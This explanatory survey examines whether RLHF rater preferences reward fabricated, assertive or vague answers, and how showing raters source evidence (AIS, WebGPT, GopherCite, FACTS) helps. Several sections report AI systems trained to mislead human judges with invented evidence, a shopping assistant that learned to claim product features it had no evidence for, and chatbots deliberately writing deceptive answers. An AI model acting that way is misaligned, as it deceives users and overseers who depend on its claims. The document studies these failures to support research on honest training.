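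Users often want detail. Miroyan and colleagues also ran one model with and without web search on the site's general-purpose version, with citations hidden. Over 544 comparisons, neither version won significantly more often. On factual questions, however, users preferred the version with search, and the researchers thought this was because its replies typically gave precise dates, names and figures. If those details came from the pages it had found, users were rewarding grounded answers without seeing the evidence, and a developer who trained raters to distrust detail would lose that useful signal.

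An experiment can separate how much raters value detail from how much they value support. Researchers write four versions of each answer, with few or many specific claims and with all or half of them supported, keeping length and tone as similar as possible. One group of raters chooses between the versions without being told which claims are supported, and a second group makes the same choices with the unsupported claims marked. If the fabricated versions do well only in the first group, raters are failing to notice the fabrications, but if they do equally well in the second, raters are choosing them knowingly.

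### Assertive answers and the errors inside them

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) changed the tone of answers directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They first collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group checked each text for ten types of error, so that looking for errors would not influence the quality scores.

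The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the material in the prompt lowered it much less. Four types, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no measurable effect, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so this doesn't mean raters would tolerate them.

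The low weight on factual errors could mean that the people scoring quality knew about the errors and forgave them, or that they missed errors the other group found. Using separate groups kept the judgements independent, but it left no record of whether a person who gave a high score had seen the mistake. The error marks were also unreliable. Annotators agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and errors in a measurement usually make its weight look smaller.

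Raters also let their general impression of an answer influence how they judge its facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text written for a different prompt and told them to judge its facts regardless of the request. The mismatch didn't make the text any less accurate, but raters marked such texts as containing more factual errors. Raters can therefore think a claim is false because the rest of the answer is bad, and they presumably make the opposite mistake when the answer is good.

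To test the effect of tone, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. They labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves and compared their labels with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive text. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

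The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard because they had a hypothesis about the result, and they acknowledged that the labels were not strictly unbiased. The models are also long out of date, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the pattern fits the experiments on confident advisers, and it shows that raters failed to notice errors, which a record of their choices alone can't show.

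A third group rated how assertive each text was, and these ratings correlated strongly with the quality scores (0.68). Assertive writing may raise the score, or good answers may simply sound more assertive. The answers that the researchers made cautious through hidden instructions received the lowest quality scores, but this doesn't show that the cautious tone lowered them, because the instructions also changed the content. They told the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. When asked about sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make ordinary gin. A rater could have marked this down for answering the wrong question rather than for sounding cautious.

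### Two deceptive answers side by side

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on confidence. In its human evaluation, student volunteers read pairs of answers to the same prompt and chose the one more likely to influence their own thinking or decision. A monitoring model had flagged both answers as deceptive, meaning that they misled the reader on purpose. The model that wrote each answer had also reported how firmly it could defend that answer, a measure called commitment. The students did not see these reports.

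The study reports that students chose the answer with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons (37 of 47, 95% confidence interval 64% to 89%). The researchers collected 64 judgements from 15 students, but this figure excludes 13 in which the two answers reported equal commitment and four in which the student found them equally convincing. Counting those four as comparisons that the more committed answer did not win lowers the share to 73%.

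Because both answers were deceptive, the result can't show that people prefer deception to honesty. It also can't isolate the effect of confidence. One answer in each pair came from the model Qwen3-32B and the other from a version trained to favour unethical options, so the two could also differ in content, style and quality of argument. The model's reported commitment was only a rough guide to how confident an answer sounded. In a related task, its correlation with readers' ratings of that confidence was 0.32.

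In that related task, 22 students labeled 231 answers as deceptive or not. Asad and colleagues treated these labels as correct and used them to check the monitoring model, so the monitor's high score (0.92 out of 1 for deceptive answers) measures how well it agreed with the students. The task didn't measure how well the students could spot deception. The students also saw the model's private reasoning, which sometimes stated a plan to mislead and which an ordinary user would not see.

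In the labelling task, answers that the students labelled deceptive sounded about as confident as the others, averaging 7.4 on a ten-point scale compared with 7.9. Tone would therefore have given a rater little help in spotting them.

### Vague answers: people and preference models

The evidence so far suggests that raters reward detail and confidence. The models that stand in for raters seem to favor vagueness more than human raters do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For vagueness, they used 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, then rewrite the result back into a specific answer. Both answers in each pair had therefore been rewritten, so neither stood out as the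 original.

In an example about the benefits of exercise, the specific version is that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version is that it helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. Like answer B about the library, the vague version could appear in almost any article on the subject.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice served as the human verdict. On average, four reward models disagreed with that verdict on more than half of the vagueness pairs, which is no better than chance. The reward models chose vague answers much more often than people did, and general-purpose models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured them more than people did.

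Bharadwaj and colleagues ran similar tests for length, list formatting, jargon and excessive agreement with the user. Averaged over all five features, answers with more of a feature were slightly less likely to win when people judged (a correlation of −0.12) and more likely to win when a strong reward model did (+0.36).

One explanation is that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so raters penalize them less often in the data that reward models learn from. This is plausible but hard to confirm from the test pairs, because the vague answers also covered more aspects of each question, and a reward model that had learned to score broad coverage highly would give them higher scores for that reason. The researchers chose scientific questions because they need precise answers, so people may tolerate vagueness more in everyday conversation.

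These results suggest that human raters would seldom choose B over A or C for the library question. A developer who checks only for invented detail could still end up with vague answers, because the reward model may favour them even when the raters did not.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters' choices often don't reflect anything they value, although an audit assumes that they do. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about and give different answers when asked again.

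Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They then examined 44 of these conflicts in which the prompt and reply were identical. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, as when one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 14 seemed to be opinions formed on the spot, such as two very different scores for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These proportions describe ratings already known to conflict, so they don't show that most ratings lack a real preference. The researchers also accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

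People can choose inconsistently even when they have a preference. In the memory study, they repeated 68% of their choices. This would happen if they leaned towards one answer in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, and that weak preference would still be worth learning from. It would also happen if they had a firm preference in 36% of pairs and chose at random in the rest, where their choices would not be worth learning from.

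Random choices would do limited damage to an audit. If 30% of choices were random, the weights of 0.10 and 1.5 in the invented case would come out at roughly 0.07 and 1.0. Both would be too small, but full support would still count as much as about 15 specific claims. It would be more serious if raters without an opinion used a shortcut, such as picking the answer with more numbers in it, because the weight on specific claims would then partly reflect how often raters were undecided.

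Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence that inconsistent raters can shift ratings in one direction. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Whether removing them would produce a better reward model is untested.

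A project can check for shortcuts by showing raters some pairs twice, days apart and with the answers in the opposite order. The auditor then fits the regression separately to choices that stayed the same and choices that changed. If unsupported claims win only among the choices that changed, raters are probably using detail to decide when they have no view, and offering a "no preference" option might help. But a choice that stays the same can still rest on a mistake, because a rater who believes a fabricated date the first time will probably believe it again.

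## What training on these ratings does to models

A rater who accepts an invented date makes a mistake in one comparison. Several conditions must hold before training on such mistakes makes a model fabricate regularly. Fabrication can also increase for reasons unrelated to raters.

### From a rater's mistake to a model's habit

Raters' mistakes bias a model only if they lean the same way. If some raters are too fond of exact dates and others are equally suspicious of them, their choices roughly cancel out. But raters can share mistakes. The three people who judged medical answers for Kwok and colleagues agreed with each other far more than with the facts.

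The reward model then has to learn the raters' preference. Unless the prompt includes the source, the model can learn only from features of the text, such as how many dates an answer contains.

Training can teach a model to fabricate only if the model already invents details sometimes during training, because the algorithm can only strengthen what the model already writes. The invented answers must also score higher than the alternatives. If the model can supply the true date, a grounded answer may score just as well, and training would then not favour the invented one.

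The penalty for drifting away from the starting model gives less protection than one might expect. If training continued until the penalized reward could rise no further, the odds of an invented answer against an honest one would be:

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

Here d is the gap between their scores and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that raters choose invented answers 52.5% of the time, which is a gap of 0.1, and that the model starts by inventing something in 1% of its answers. With the β of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used, the odds of an invented answer grow 148-fold, and the model ends up inventing something in 60% of its answers. Real training usually stops before that point, but it can still turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model.

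### When inventing pays

Suppose a model has no source for the town library's opening date and can either invent one or write "I don't know". Let G be the reward that an uncaught invention gains over "I don't know", L the reward that a caught one loses, and p the chance of being caught. On average, inventing a date changes the reward by:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive when G is greater than p × (G + L), so inventing pays as long as:

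p < G / (G + L)

If G is 1 and L is 2, inventing pays while the chance of being caught is below one third.

Some guesses are right, and a rater who checks them finds nothing to penalize. If a share *a* of guesses is right, raters have to catch more than G / [(G + L) × (1 − *a*)] of the wrong ones to make inventing a net loss. The table keeps G at 1 and L at 2.

| Guesses that are right | Wrong guesses that raters must catch |
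|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| A quarter | 44% |
| Half | 67% |
| Two-thirds | 100% |

Above two-thirds, guessing pays even if raters catch every error.

In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, readers who had no warning flagged 25% of subtle fabrications and 48% of obvious ones. If raters flagged fabrications at the same rates and a quarter of the model's guesses were right, training would penalise obvious fabrications and reward subtle ones.

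Noticing an invention may not stop raters from rewarding it. In the study by Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues, people who correctly recognized a falsehood had still picked it over an admission of ignorance 66% of the time. For raters like that, L is negative, and inventing gets a higher average rating than admitting ignorance, however often they catch it.

The calculation also assumes that the reward model reproduces each rater's verdict. Without the source, it can't distinguish invented dates from real ones and will give both roughly the same score. Suppose 30% of the exact dates in the preference data are invented, and raters penalize every invented date and reward every real one. The penalized share is still below one third, so inventing a date increases the expected reward.

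### Raters with three minutes

The best-known experiment on this problem comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models of that time on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

For the passage questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

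People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question about a passage, which they could consult, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The last two columns give the results before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
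|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more outputs even though the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, their judgments ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They were still careful, since they used the full three minutes both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

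The trained model often persuaded people with invented evidence. When asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, it supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. One reader agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model had also fabricated evidence before this training, but some of it had been nonsensical or irrelevant. Wen and colleagues did not count fabrications, so their study shows that the fabrications became more convincing but not whether they became more common.

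Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but training cut them off after 482. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as impossible to answer from the shortened passages. The reward models never received the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time and argued for whichever answer had that letter.

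They then gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original setup. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that the missing text was the main obstacle to learning the right answers. But they restored it to the model and the reward model together, so we can't tell which one's access to it mattered more. They tested only the Chatbot Arena version and did not repeat the study with people.

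A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people too rushed to check it. The second point is fair, since many raters do work without the source. The first is weaker, because a developer who wanted correct answers would normally let the chatbot read the passage it was asked about. We can therefore learn little about ordinary training from the experiment, but it does show that when neither the writer nor the judge has the evidence, training can end up improving only the argument.

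### Claims about a product the customer cannot inspect

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured fabrication more directly in *Machine Bullshit*. (The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth.) They tested a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8B in 1,200 scenarios where a customer wanted a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. Each scenario had three versions. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that the product lacked it, or left the feature out.

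| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row shows fabrication in the strict sense, because the assistant had no evidence either way. In those cases, the share of answers in which the assistant admitted the information was missing fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model internally assigned to each claim being true. These estimates suggested that training had changed what the model asserted much more than what it could tell about the products.

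In this training, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the preferences, with no human raters involved, according to the team's companion paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The simulated customer rated the conversation before finding out whether the product had the feature, so it had almost no chance of catching an invention. This is the extreme case of the break-even formula, and the result matches the formula's prediction. People might have been more sceptical, but participants who later talked to a model trained this way rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average before learning what they had really chosen.

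The effect was weak outside the shopping scenarios. On a general test of hallucination, the model's average score fell from 0.44 to 0.43 (higher is better). Liang and colleagues also used a model to label claims made without evidence. These claims increased by 55.6% in the shopping scenarios, but only by about 9.4% in a wider set of assistant tasks and 4.2% on political questions. The labels are less reliable than the figures in the table, because people applying the same categories hardly agreed with one another.

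### Rewarding changed minds

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), rewarded models for changing people's opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots that were trying to persuade them. A model with web search then checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, and its scores correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

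The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted shift. For open models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The process did not change the chatbots themselves, so the loss of accuracy came entirely from which drafts the reward model selected.

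More persuasive conversations contained more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and selection by the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims had no detectable link with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims probably appeared because a chatbot pushed to supply more facts runs out of well-supported ones.

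Raters who reward detail could have the same effect even if they never prefer a falsehood. The comparison isn't exact, because these participants reported their own opinions rather than rating answers. Training on successful conversations also doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, accurate claims rose by 4.89 points and persuasion did not change significantly.

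Accuracy fell much more between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI did not publish what it had changed in training, so these differences can't be attributed to human ratings.

### Guessing without any raters

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models would fabricate even if nobody had rated their answers. They trace the problem to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

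Their argument compares writing true statements with recognizing them. A model that writes only valid statements could also serve as a test of validity, since it would give invalid ones a low probability. If a model can't pass that test, it must therefore make errors when it writes. Leaving out two terms that are usually small, the relation is:

share of generated statements that are errors ≥ 2 × share of statements misclassified as valid or invalid

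Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. For facts like this, the researchers show that a model fresh from pretraining should have an error rate at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The opening date of a small town library probably follows no pattern either. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

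The bound applies to models that have had only pretraining and whose probabilities match their training text. Later training could teach a model to write "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that later training often fails to teach models to abstain because developers want high scores on such benchmarks. In the break-even formula, L is zero for these benchmarks, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining unless the guess is certain to be wrong.

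Their remedy is to announce a penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 2 corresponds to two-thirds, the same limit as in the last row of the break-even table. (The paper pairs a penalty of 2 with a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

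The paper proves its claim about pretraining, but its argument about benchmarks relies on incentives. Benchmark scoring doesn't change a model by itself, but it matters because developers use scores to choose between versions and because some training rewards use the same right-or-wrong marking. The paper analyses these scoring rules but does not train models under different ones to measure how much fabrication changes.

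Other research suggests that fabrication can increase even when training doesn't use human ratings. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) cites work documenting a "hallucination tax" from reinforcement learning. It also cites studies in which models trained to reason at length solved more tasks than ordinary models but hallucinated more. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) suggests that these models hallucinate more because their training concentrates on mathematics and coding, where programs can supply the reward, and neglects factual accuracy.

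Human ratings can also reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that have done so, particularly for conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), again calls it an effective remedy. This fits the break-even formula, because raters are likely to catch a well-known conspiracy theory but unlikely to catch a wrong opening date for a library.

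### Rewards for accuracy, and their price

Rewarding models for sounding right may encourage fabrication. In an extra experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded them for correct answers instead. Accuracy improved, and these models misled people far less than models trained on imitations of human judgement. But the reward ignored the quality of the explanations, and on the passage questions the explanations often left readers unsure what to think.

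Longer answers have no single correct version to compare them with, so a common approach is to split each answer into claims and reward precision, the share of claims that are true. A model can raise its precision by writing less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that also rewarding detail doesn't fully solve this, because the model can then add true statements that have little to do with the question. The paper therefore uses a reward that combines accuracy, detail and relevance.

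*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) expresses the trade-off as a weighted sum of precision, recall (the share of relevant facts that the answer includes), and a third term not covered here. To see how the weights matter, suppose a full history of the town library would contain ten facts and the model has evidence for six of them.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | Score with equal weights | Score with recall weighted five times as much |
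|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 100% | 10% | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| All six supported claims | 100% | 60% | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| The six plus six guesses, one of them right | 58% | 70% | 1.28 | 4.08 |

Precision alone would score the first two answers equally, and if even supported claims carry a small risk of error, it would favor the single safe claim. When precision and recall have equal weight, the model scores best by stating everything it has evidence for and nothing more. When recall counts five times as much as precision, guessing again scores best, as it does with raters who love detail.

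*From Refuse to Richness* tries to improve the reward by listing the key points a good answer to each question should cover, then rewarding answers for covering those points and for being supported by evidence. This discourages empty answers more precisely than a general reward for length, but a person or model has to write the list for every question. Checking is also slow. One recent method for verifying long answers can take several minutes per response, and training requires a very large number of responses. The knowledge-consistency method avoids live searches by preparing a checklist in advance and using a second model to estimate whether claims are true. That estimate can be wrong, and a chatbot may learn to exploit the errors.

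Most of these rewards depend on whether a claim is true, so a lucky guess still gets full credit. They discourage fabrication but don't necessarily teach a model to stay within its evidence.

### How much of the blame belongs to ratings

None of this research measures how much of the fabrication in current models comes from human ratings rather than other causes. Models can fabricate without being trained on ratings. The model that Wen and colleagues started from had learned only to predict and imitate text, and it already made up evidence. Right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics and coding, which need no human raters, can also encourage guessing.

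Ratings given without evidence can still make fabrication much worse, as they did with the shopping assistant, although its raters were simulated. They can also make fabrication harder to spot, because training keeps the inventions that raters accept and discards those they catch. Human ratings therefore probably have less to do with why models fabricate at all than with which fabrications survive training. Some experiments support this conclusion for older and smaller models, but it is an extrapolation for the newest ones, which learn from a mixture of human, model and program-based rewards that developers rarely describe in full.

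To measure how much fabrication comes from rating without the source, a developer could train two copies of its model from the same starting point and compare their unsupported claims. Raters would see the source for one copy's preference data but not for the other's, and each reward model would receive only what its raters saw.

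## Giving raters the evidence

The invented date in answer C about the town library would fool few raters who had the library's source open beside it. Even search results helped people in the follow-up experiment by Nahar and colleagues. A rating task can build on this by narrowing the question. Instead of deciding whether an answer is good, or even true, the rater decides whether a particular passage supports it. The procedure has five steps:

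1. The designer fixes what counts as evidence before anyone rates. For a model that searches the web, this could be the pages it opened. For a chatbot with memory, it could be the user's earlier messages.
2. The rater sees the passage beside the claim, along with the title of the page it comes from.
3. A program confirms that every quotation occurs in the source.
4. The rater judges whether the passage supports the claim, ignoring anything they remember about the subject.
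5. The rater can answer "cannot tell" if the passage is ambiguous or needs expert knowledge. "Not supported" means something else: the rater understood the passage and did not find the claim in it.

The third step takes little effort, and it would have caught the made-up quotations that persuaded readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. But a text-matching program can't judge whether a genuine quotation is relevant to the claim, so people still have to do the fourth step.

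### Is the answer clear, and does the source support it?

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) introduced a test, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), that raters can use to judge whether sources support a statement. A statement s passes against a set of passages P if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s."

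Many answers make sense only in the context of a conversation, so the rater first has to work out the full statement. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the model replies, "He was 25 years old." The rater would then check whether George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out. A passage with his date of birth and the album's release date supports this, even if it doesn't mention his age.

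Raters apply the test in two stages. They first see the answer and the conversation, without the source, and say whether they can understand everything in the answer. If they can, they then see the source and say whether it supports the whole answer. Hiding the source at first matters because a rater who has read it can use it to fill gaps in an unclear answer. An answer fails if even one detail is unsupported or if its wording leaves out important context.

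Nine trained annotators tried the test, with five judging each answer. In one task, small language models answered questions about a document. When the models had the document, annotators found that it fully supported 87% to 88% of the answers they could understand. When the researchers withheld it from the models, the share fell to between 22% and 25%, so the ratings tracked whether a model had the evidence.

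Annotators agreed fairly well with each other about whether answers were supported, with agreement scores of 0.69 to 0.79 across four datasets (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed less with two of the researchers, who rated a small sample and were stricter about ambiguous cases.

The support score excludes answers that raters could not understand, so it can overstate how well a model performs. One model scored 83% for support, but only 43% of its answers were clear enough to judge, so about 36% of all its answers passed both stages. The test also does not penalize vague answers, so Answer B ("the early twentieth century, with community support") would pass both stages.

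### WebGPT and GopherCite

Two early systems were trained on ratings from people who could see quotations. OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) searched the web and collected extracts to cite. The software saved an extract only if it found the same text on the page. Raters then compared two answers, each shown with its extracts, which took about ten minutes. They did not have to do their own research. They judged how trustworthy the sources were, marked how much support each claim had, compared the answers on several points and chose the more useful one.

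For most of the project, raters had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons, and training used only the final choice. The instructions told raters to weigh unsupported information most heavily, but a final choice doesn't show whether a rater did so. Nakano and colleagues tried training the reward model to predict some of the other judgements as well, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy.

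Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to answers written by people using the same browser in 56% of comparisons. A new group of raters, who saw the model's answers without citations, preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers in 69% of comparisons. Neither figure measures how many of the model's claims were supported.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, a model whose answers each consisted of a claim and a quotation. The software could restrict the model to exact text from the source while it was quoting. Raters judged separately whether the claim was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true. They also said which of two answers they preferred.

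Asking raters about plausibility and support separately revealed different faults. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in the poem *9-3*, GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted a genuine verse that contains no date. Raters marked this specific-sounding claim as plausible but unsupported. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does. The quotation supported this reply, but the reply doesn't answer the question.

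Menick and colleagues also tested whether raters paid attention to the evidence. They took reference answers to 115 questions and changed only the supporting text. Raters accepted 83.5% of the answers as plausible and supported when the evidence was a paragraph chosen by a person, and 3.5% when it was a random sentence from the same Wikipedia article. Random sentences are easy to reject, however. When software picked the sentence with the most similar wording, raters accepted 51.3%, and some of those sentences probably did support the answer.

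Preference followed support only loosely. In the next comparison, raters chose between models' answers to open-ended questions and popular Reddit answers that included links.

| System | Answers that were plausible and supported | Preferred to the Reddit answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model that chose its own quotation | 20.7% | 30.4% |
| Untrained model with a quotation matched by software | 42.1% | 35.8% |
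| GopherCite, best of 64 attempts | 57.9% | 41.7% |

Between the first two rows, the share of supported answers doubled, but preference rose by only about five points, which is within the margin of error. Preference against a strong rival wouldn't rise as much as support anyway, but the researchers also noticed that raters often chose an answer for its structure rather than its content. Anyone who wants support to count should therefore record it separately and train on it. GopherCite's reward model, for example, learned to predict both whether raters would find an answer plausible and supported and which answer they would prefer.

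### Grounding benchmarks since 2025

Newer evaluations mostly leave the judging to language models. In Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), each prompt contains a request and a whole document of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. Several judge models first disqualify answers that don't fulfil the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, about half private, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version, which keeps the prompts but updates the judges.

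Disqualification fixes a weakness in AIS, which lets a model score well by writing almost nothing. Answer D ("I don't know") would be disqualified if the document contained the opening date. The people who wrote the prompts were told to avoid anything that needed expert knowledge or logical reasoning, so the benchmark tests whether models stick to a document better than it tests whether they draw sound inferences from it.

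*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o. The answers came from 45 entries to TREC, a yearly evaluation of search technology. Judges read one sentence and one cited passage at a time and rated whether the passage gave the sentence full, partial or no support. People who worked without help gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. They chose "no support" for 35% of sentences, compared with 18% for GPT-4o.

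Another person then judged 537 of the disagreements without help and agreed with GPT-4o on about half and with the original judge on about a third. One person's opinion doesn't settle who was right, but some of the original judges' mistakes were clear, even though the judges were trained and had only a short passage to check. One marked "no support" for a sentence about two singers both being 19, although the passage gave both ages. Others marked "full support" when the passage lacked the claim, perhaps because they remembered it from elsewhere.

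When people could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement rose to 72%. These judgements covered different topics, which may explain part of the rise, but people also seem to have deferred to the model unless it was obviously wrong.

### How much of the source to show

Reading the evidence takes up most of a rater's time. By the end of the AIS study, annotators needed an average of 73 seconds to judge a reply in a conversation but 264 seconds to judge a summary against a full news article. At 240 words a minute, the longest FACTS documents would take a person about 100 minutes each to read. Thakur and colleagues used passages of only 500 to 1,000 characters and still didn't have the resources to check every citation. They checked only the first one for each sentence, so a sentence supported only by its second citation could count as unsupported.

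A short extract saves raters time but leaves out the surrounding text. A project can compromise by showing the extract with a few sentences on either side and letting raters open the full document. It can then give a second group the whole document for a sample of the same claims. If many claims pass with the extract and fail with the document, the extracts are misleading.

The designer also has to decide whether the model or an independent researcher chooses the source. Letting the model choose takes little extra work and tests grounding directly if the model actually used the source, but it gives the model an incentive to pick whatever raters will find convincing. An independent researcher avoids that problem but has to do another search for every question. Independent sources also test truth more than grounding, so a lucky guess would pass. A project concerned with fabrication can use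 the model's own sources for every answer and independent ones for a sample.

Projects also differ on whether common knowledge counts as support. WebGPT's raters could count it, which saves time but lets raters rely on their memories, as some TREC judges did and were misled. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) required a citation even for the statement that the Pope is Catholic. That rule is tedious but easier to apply consistently.

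### Colouring the doubtful phrases

Another way to save reading time is to mark the parts of an answer that don't seem to match the source. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of doing this in two experiments with 208 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, a source and an answer that mixed correct statements with errors. There were three kinds of display, which coloured everything from red to green by how well it matched the source, coloured only the doubtful parts, or added numerical scores. Each kind had two versions, one marking phrases and the other individual terms, mostly single words. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the system and how easily they could check the answer.

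| Display | Trust, experiment 1 | Trust, experiment 2 | Ease of checking, experiment 1 | Ease of checking, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| All phrases coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Phrases with scores | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| All terms coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
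| Doubtful terms coloured | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 |
| Terms with scores | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

Participants' favourite display was the one with all phrases coloured. They rated it significantly easier to check than the unmarked answer in the first experiment, but not in the second. Colouring every term seemed to help in the first experiment but significantly hurt in the second, where the answers had more terms to mark. Scores on individual terms performed worst.

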